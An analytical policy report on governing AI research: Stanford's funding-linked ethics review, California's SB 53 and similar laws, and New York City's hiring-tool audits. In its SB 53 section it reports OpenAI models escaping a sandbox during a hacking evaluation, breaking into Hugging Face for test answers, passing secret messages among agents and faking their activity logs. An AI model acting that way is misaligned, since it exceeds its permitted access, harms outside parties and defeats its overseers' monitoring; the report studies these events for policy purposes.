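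Suppose computer scientists ask for $75,000 to build a model that predicts which first-year students will drop out, so that advisers can offer help early. The model will use records of when students log in to course websites. The institutional review board would look at how the team protects the records of the students it studies. In their statement to the ethics panel, the researchers raise a different risk, that the model may be less accurate for students from poor families, who are more likely to share a computer. They commit to testing its accuracy separately by family income.

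A sociologist on the panel raises a risk the team has missed. A college that wanted a better graduation rate could use the predictions to push struggling students out before they counted in its statistics. The team offers to state the intended use in its paper. The panel replies that a sentence in a paper would not stop such a college, and asks for a change to the design. In the next round, the team drops the risk score. The model will instead suggest a kind of help, such as a tutor or an emergency loan, and show it only to the student's adviser.

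The panel recommends funding on condition that the team puts the new design and the income test into a written addendum and covers both in its annual grant report. HAI then releases the $75,000. A company that later copied the idea could put the score back, and the panel could do nothing about it.

### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 6 for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a reply on all 6 large proposals and on 10 of the seed proposals, 3 of which needed more than one further round. It eventually supported all 41. The discussions may have fixed every serious problem, or professors may have been reluctant to turn down their colleagues. Because the panel refused no proposals that year, it is also unclear what would happen if it disagreed with a determined applicant.

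The best evidence that the panel added something is in the documents, which show that on 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised an ethical issue the researchers had not mentioned. They most often pointed to possible harm to particular groups, such as people too poor to use a new tool.

Evidence that the research changed is weaker. Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the process had influenced their project's design. The published version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true figure could be less than half or about three quarters. Everyone who responded was willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a further round would do so only if required.

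Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change. One engineering team working on sensing in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

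These are the researchers' own accounts, and there was no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. Researchers who hope for another grant also have a reason to speak well of the process. Above all, a survey taken soon after the review cannot show whether researchers kept their commitments or whether the review prevented any harm.

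### Later results and other universities

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these totals in a letter to the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of computer science. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These percentages reflect the concerns of applicants and reviewers and don't measure how often the review prevented harm.

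The letter does describe one case in which the process uncovered a danger. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the statement template, the researchers realised that somebody could use the tool to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The team consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more advice. This led the panel's staff to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

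HAI still requires the review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and listed the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. But the process has not spread far. Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring it and that several large technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model. Stanford's accounts do not mention any other university making it a condition of funding. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) mentions pools of ethics advisers at Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah, which may be the closest equivalents. Researchers can consult these advisers, but such advice tends to reach people who were already concerned.

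Public funders could apply the idea much more widely. Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics check, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Staff or outside experts screened the proposals and sent the difficult ones for a fuller assessment. American funders mostly ask about benefits, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that this gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford's letter urged the National Science Foundation to ask about both benefits and harms.

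### Impact statements at conferences

AI conferences tried a similar idea at the end of a project instead of the start. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covers harm to society among many other topics. It also published ethics guidelines that year and, on ethical grounds, rejected one paper and accepted several others only conditionally.

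By the time a paper reaches a conference, its authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a reviewer objects at that stage. The study used ICLR, which makes all its submissions and reviews public, and found 446 papers that received an ethics flag, did not appear at the conference and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 of them, nothing relevant to the objection had changed, and in another 153, mainly the wording had changed. Only 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures that addressed the objection, such as a safety evaluation or the removal of identifying details.

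The 17% is not comparable with Stanford's 58% because Stanford asked researchers for their opinion, while Nishi and colleagues compared documents. They also could not count projects that researchers had abandoned because of a flag. Four of the 16 Stanford interviewees (25%) could name a specific change, which is not far from 17%. Early review probably helps because projects are still easy to change, but nobody has yet compared early and late review on the same measure.

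In the conference study, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. Stanford could face a similar problem, because its panel has most of its influence before HAI releases the money. Afterwards, the panel depends on the annual report and on researchers' hopes of another grant.

### Research that companies pay for themselves

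In March 2018, a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht called for peer reviewers to make researchers address the harm their work could do. Stanford set up its review in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's letter, and by that December researchers were telling interviewers about their completed reviews. That public call led to a working rule in less than three years, and the rule affected its first grants in the year it began.

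Early review addresses only half of the Collingridge dilemma, because a project's effects are hardest to predict at the start. Huang and Wittmayer (2026) note that ethical problems often emerge only after a committee has approved a project, as circumstances change. Frontier models make this worse because they have no single planned use and their developers cannot be sure before training what the models will be able to do. The technology also changes so much within a year that a yearly report would be a poor safeguard.

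The larger obstacle is that no outside body controls the budget for a company's own research, whereas a university can withhold a grant. Companies could instead tie review to other resources they control internally. Bernstein and colleagues suggest the approval of new staff positions. Computing time might work better for frontier models, since training one requires a great deal of it. A panel that had to agree before a large training run began would have much the same power as Stanford's.

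A similar panel inside a company would not have the same independence. HAI can overrule its panel too, but it loses little by waiting two weeks to release a $75,000 grant, while a company may lose its lead over a rival. Some companies have still used internal review. Microsoft has run a research ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as on participants. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits a review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But a company can abolish a review body it sets up. Google announced an outside ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after staff objected to one of the members.

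Some recent proposals try to make internal reviewers harder to ignore. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends auditors who report directly to the board of directors. They would check whether a company's safety controls work, as the board committees under the White House accord are meant to do, but would not decide which research goes ahead. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) is closer to Stanford's approach. It proposes bodies that have members from varied backgrounds and can veto AI projects, with funding that depends on accepting the veto. It also acknowledges that institutional review boards vary in quality and can be captured by the institutions they serve. A forum post, *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?*, suggests that developers review experiments on AI systems to protect the systems, in case their welfare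 matters. Such reviews would do little about harm to society.

Other proposals would involve the government. The paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026) bases a regulatory framework on institutional review boards and the Food and Drug Administration, because medical research also had risks that nobody could list in advance. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, would require developers to tell the government in confidence how far they have automated their own research. If other safeguards failed, the government could ask a court to halt development. This would give outsiders information about company research and power over it, both of which they now lack. But Congress would have to pass it first, whereas Stanford could act quickly because it did not need legislation.

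## Disclosure and incident reports: California's frontier AI law

Legislatures, unlike outside funders, can order frontier developers to answer questions about their research. California was the first American state to do so, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law lets each company choose its own safety practices but requires it to publish them, follow them and report certain serious incidents to the state.

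### The evidence dilemma

SB 53 is an attempt to deal with the evidence dilemma. A legislature that acts early may lock in a bad rule, and one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Waiting makes most sense when the evidence will emerge anyway. But much of the evidence about frontier models is held inside the companies that build them, so legislators who simply wait could know little more in a year than they do today.

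California first tried a stricter law. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could cause mass deaths, to be able to shut them down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

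*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group Newsom had set up, proposed "trust but verify" instead. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains how SB 53 applies the idea. The state trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

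Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Less than a year is quick for a statute, although nearly two years had passed since SB 1047 was introduced.

### What companies have to do

The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used to refine it afterwards. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that smaller companies' models could also become dangerous and that the state may then need another law.

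Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool falls outside the law, even if it affects many applicants.

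Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards they then apply, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures. But a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a vague framework with fewer commitments to break.

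Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. The company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it is still testing or using only internally. Instead, it sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

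Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

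The company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California's public records law does not apply to any of these reports, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them.

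Employees are a second source of information. A frontier developer must not silence or punish a covered employee who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

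Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection under the act. It now covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger outside those duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations but may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

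Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the disclosure duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even if every breach were detected, a fine of that size would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the company, and skipping a set of safety tests could be worth far more. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its release report faces no fine under the act.

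The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised this arrangement, though it acknowledged that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. When critics attacked the law in 2026, Newsom's spokesperson replied that it was designed to be updated as threats evolved. However, the yearly review only has to consider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and not "critical safety incident", which turned out to matter most. Cal OES can accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least as strict, but the act gives the office no power to widen the definition of an incident or otherwise add to what companies must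 report.

### The first year

Outsiders know very little about what companies have filed. Cal OES keeps the incident reports and quarterly summaries confidential, and its first anonymised account is not due until 2027. On 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark suggests that the state had done little visible verification by then.

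The public documents have been more useful, mainly to critics. In February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, complained that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September, the watchdog group the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

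No court has ruled on either complaint. Both show how SB 53 goes further than a voluntary pledge, since the state can sue a company that breaks its published framework. They also show a weakness of letting companies write their own rules. The February dispute was partly about what OpenAI's text meant, and OpenAI can loosen the next version as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

California has not announced a fine under the act, but Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, which raised the question of what kinds of incidents should be reported to the state.

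California has not settled how to prioritize the incident reports it receives. Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may choose which reports from the public to read. Apart from the two deadlines, the act has no severity scale that officials could use to decide which report to investigate first. Singer and colleagues list prioritization among the decisions California still has to make, along with which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be. One of them has since joined Cal OES, and another has joined Anthropic. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require a report but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep, so a company could report on time and still delete the logs that would explain what happened.

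### The hack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

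At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth has three conditions:

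| Condition | Did the hack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguably. The models cheated on the test, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful. The hack was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion of damage. |

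The statute excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. Arnold and Llerena's reading of the second condition is closer to the statute than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The case for the first condition grew stronger after they wrote. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before this report. The findings might not have changed that view, because the third condition would still have been in doubt, but an official would want to know them before deciding.

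Arnold and Llerena object that under SB 53, a company needs to know how serious an incident was to tell whether it must report it, though the report is supposed to produce that information. The company also makes the first decision about whether to report, when it has the most to lose from a report and outsiders know the least.

Because OpenAI had no duty to report, the public learned what it chose to reveal. The company let the two nonprofits examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well it had responded. Reuters later connected OpenAI with another incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not require reports on the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident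 involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible in general, but an AI system breaking into another company against its developer's wishes is close to what the law's drafters were worried about.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked for a stricter law. It had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. These changes would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. They would not clearly cover a model that deceived its developer or sabotaged the monitoring inside the developer's own network, though either could be a warning of something worse.

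Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report any incident that would change what officials know about the risks. This would include an unexpected result, an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. To offset the larger number of reports, they would relax the deadlines for most of them. They would also give an agency power to adjust the categories and ask follow-up questions. Companies would be less certain about what they must report, since "unexpected" is at least as hard to define as "deceptive".

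Even a well-drafted duty on frontier developers would miss some dangers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. A developer's internal monitoring can't detect incidents once someone else is running the model, so the reports would have to come from victims, security companies and researchers. SB 53 already lets the public report incidents, but only those that involve frontier models.

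### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
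| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York also gives the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the most recent of the three. OpenAI supported SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, and The Next Web describes both as stronger than California's law.

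Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face hack, which fell outside that definition. Copying the law lets companies write one report for three states. OpenAI has made this a strategy called "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint that OpenAI published for this in June. But a drafting mistake gets copied too, and three legislatures now have to correct it.

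### Wait, prepare or regulate

Some critics would have preferred California to wait. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) compares waiting to holding a real option, which in finance is the right to invest later without the obligation to do so. A legislature that waits can still act when it knows more, but it would find a statute hard to repeal once passed.

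A simple model shows when waiting pays. Suppose a legislature would adopt a rule if it had to decide today. The rule costs C whether or not the danger is real, and the chance that the danger is real is q. Waiting a year has a chance r of settling the question, and if the danger is real, it does harm worth D in the meantime. Waiting is better when

r × (1 − q) × C > q × D

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary rule, and the right side is the expected harm from delay. Suppose the rule would cost $2 billion, the danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do $3 billion of harm in a year if it is, and waiting has a 50% chance of settling the matter. The saving is $800 million and the harm is $600 million, so the legislature should wait. If new incidents raise the chance that the danger is real to 40%, the saving falls to $600 million and the harm rises to $1.2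 billion, so it should act. These figures are invented, but the formula shows why both sides can agree on the theory and still disagree about AI. Waiting is worth nothing if r is zero, which means that nobody is collecting the evidence.

SB 53 can be defended in these terms, as a low-burden way to raise r. Rinehart's own essay supports a similar argument, saying that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But in the first year, the evidence that changed the debate came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and the two nonprofits. Some of it may also have been in the confidential summaries, but if so, the legislators who were supposed to learn from it did not seem to know about it in August.

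Dickinson and Frazier (2025) made another case for restraint in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, published the day after Newsom signed the law. They argue that statutes about a particular technology are "sticky". Companies build their procedures around them, and a big state's rule can spread across the country, as California's furniture flammability standard did, with health costs that people understood only later. They would let courts apply existing law, and they would give any new statute an expiry date, a review of its results, and a start date that depends on the government's readiness to enforce it. They also warn that disclosure produces only the appearance of oversight without officials who can assess it.

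Two of their predictions appear correct so far. The incident definition spread to other states with its faults, and Bauer-Kahan's remark suggests that the documents arrived before the state could judge them. SB 53 also has no expiry date. Their worry that early laws overburden companies has less support. The main complaint about SB 53 is that it requires too little, and the company at the centre of the 2026 incidents has made the same complaint. Courts may still obtain more from OpenAI than Cal OES has, through the class action over the hack, but only after the event.

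Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that legislators are bad at predicting technology but think simply waiting wastes time. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may respond too late or badly. They would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost any amount of public money on the government's ability to understand AI and regulate it if necessary. They believe even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) would justify the expense. They also consider this politically realistic, because legislatures pass transparency laws but not sweeping ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found the same pattern.

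California's experience supports their point about capacity. The state had a law, a portal and a deadline, but the act gave Cal OES no power to inspect a company or demand its records. It is harder to accept that the cost of preparation hardly matters, because experts who can test frontier models are scarce and money does not quickly produce more of them. A government that has built its capacity must also know when to use the option. It can still keep deciding that the evidence is not good enough, particularly when acting would anger an important local industry. Options can also disappear. Bullock himself argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the best federal bill so far would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

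Others think disclosure alone is no longer enough. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Both claims are hard to check. The bill's annual audits could have missed an attack that developed over a few weeks, and a shutdown switch is useful only if somebody notices in time. SB 1047 might at least have given an outside auditor a right of access that OpenAI could not limit to 18 days.

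Newsom has moved towards this view. On 18 September he ordered agencies to recommend stronger rules, and they did so two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the proposals. The state would set baseline standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. It would no longer rely on companies to choose their own practices, though it would keep the reporting system that SB 53 began.

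Some who accept the need for regulation would not go that far. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The same institute had published Rinehart's case for waiting 20 months earlier, which shows how far the argument had moved. Singer and colleagues also call SB 53 a first step and say others should follow. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one summer's failures are enough evidence for the next step. They are probably enough to justify a wider reporting duty, which costs little and would be easy to narrow again. They are weaker evidence for what a baseline safety standard should contain, because much of what went wrong inside OpenAI is still unknown.

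The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. A new California law usually takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about 17 months after the Hugging Face hack. If the length of the tasks that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow roughly 20-fold in those 17 months.

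## Compulsory audits: New York City's hiring law and audits of AI developers

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their safety work but not to let outsiders check it. New York City has required outside checks of a much simpler kind of AI since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial AI.

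The results matter beyond hiring, because many plans for controlling frontier models also depend on auditors. Signatories to the White House accord, for example, have until 31 December 2026 to engage an auditor.

### What the hiring law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people using machine learning, statistics or similar methods, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in choosing them. A program that ranks CVs can count, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet does not. The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion for jobs attached to an office in the city, but not software that looks for promising people who have not applied.

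An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool before using it and every year after that. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually does not have to provide one.

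The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so fines for a year could reach about $547,500. The law does not specify whether an employer that uses two tools, or screens a thousand people, commits more than one violation a day.

City Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the Council passed it in November 2021. It took effect on 1 January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, was still writing the rules and did not start enforcement until 5 July. By then, more than three years had passed since the bill was introduced, and ChatGPT had come out. The law described the technology broadly enough that the description still applied, and the law's problems had other causes.

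### The arithmetic of a bias audit

An auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, so for women it is

12% ÷ 20% = 0.60

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women and Asian men.

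American employers usually compare the result with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978, a lower ratio suggests that a selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage and deserves a closer look. The tool in the example would have to select 160 women to reach 0.8. An employer may be able to justify a method that scores 0.60 by showing that it measures something the job requires, and a method that scores 0.85 can still be unlawful.

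Local Law 144 uses this formula but sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that employers need not take any specific action based on an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, as long as it obeyed ordinary anti-discrimination laws. The law relies instead on publicity, which is supposed to lead job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to buy better ones.

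The ratio is less informative for small groups, because a single selection can change it substantially. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such swings but also removes the smallest minorities from the results.

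Combining data can hide bias completely. The city lets several employers share one audit based on their pooled records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the official guidance because merging the data blurs differences between positions and between employers. An invented example shows how far this can go:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
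|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 344 of 1,000 (34%) | 1.23 |

The tool favours men for both jobs, but it seems to favour women in the pooled data because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. The published audit would show impact ratios of 1.00 for women and 0.81 for men, both above four fifths.

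The audit has to cover discrimination by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

### How many employers complied

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, much as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The 391 employers had posted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

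This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have sent their notices by email, and the students may have missed documents that were hard to find on a website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to have one. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, so the figures may be different for shops and warehouses. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published under the law and still found only 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

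The published audits had suspiciously good results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had posted a report with two ratios under 0.8 and taken it down before the students began their search. This evidence is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but it does not prove that they did.

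### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Much of this stems from the word "substantially" in the statute. Under the city's final rule, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it can use the same tool without an audit, because the score no longer counts for more than the interview.

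Of 26 employers that replied to questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an earlier draft of the rule would have covered most automated tools. Many employers now argue that their software does not entirely replace human judgment. That does not exempt them, but nobody checks how much weight they give the software's output, and an applicant has little chance of proving that the rule applies.

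Employers also have a good reason to argue this way. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence in court, and the city doesn't protect employers that publish their audits from such lawsuits. A company that expected a lawsuit to cost $2 million would lose less by withholding the audit, even if it had to pay the maximum fine for a whole year. The threat of federal enforcement has weakened since President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, but applicants can still sue.

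Employers were very unlikely to be fined, because the city mostly waited for complaints. To make a useful complaint, a rejected applicant would have to discover that the employer used an automated hiring tool, work out how much weight the employer gave it, and notice that the audit was missing. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports two complaints in two years.

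In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes their findings. When they tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, three quarters of their calls never reached the department. They also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 possible problems, where the department had found one.

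There were apparently only twelve test calls, and the possible problems were not proven breaches. The second review is still damaging to the department, because it used the same documents and needed no special powers. The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), it had also arranged for technical help from another city office but did not use that help consistently.

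### What the city has done since

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to direct complaints to the right people, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could make the biggest difference, since they may show how much a tool really influences a decision.

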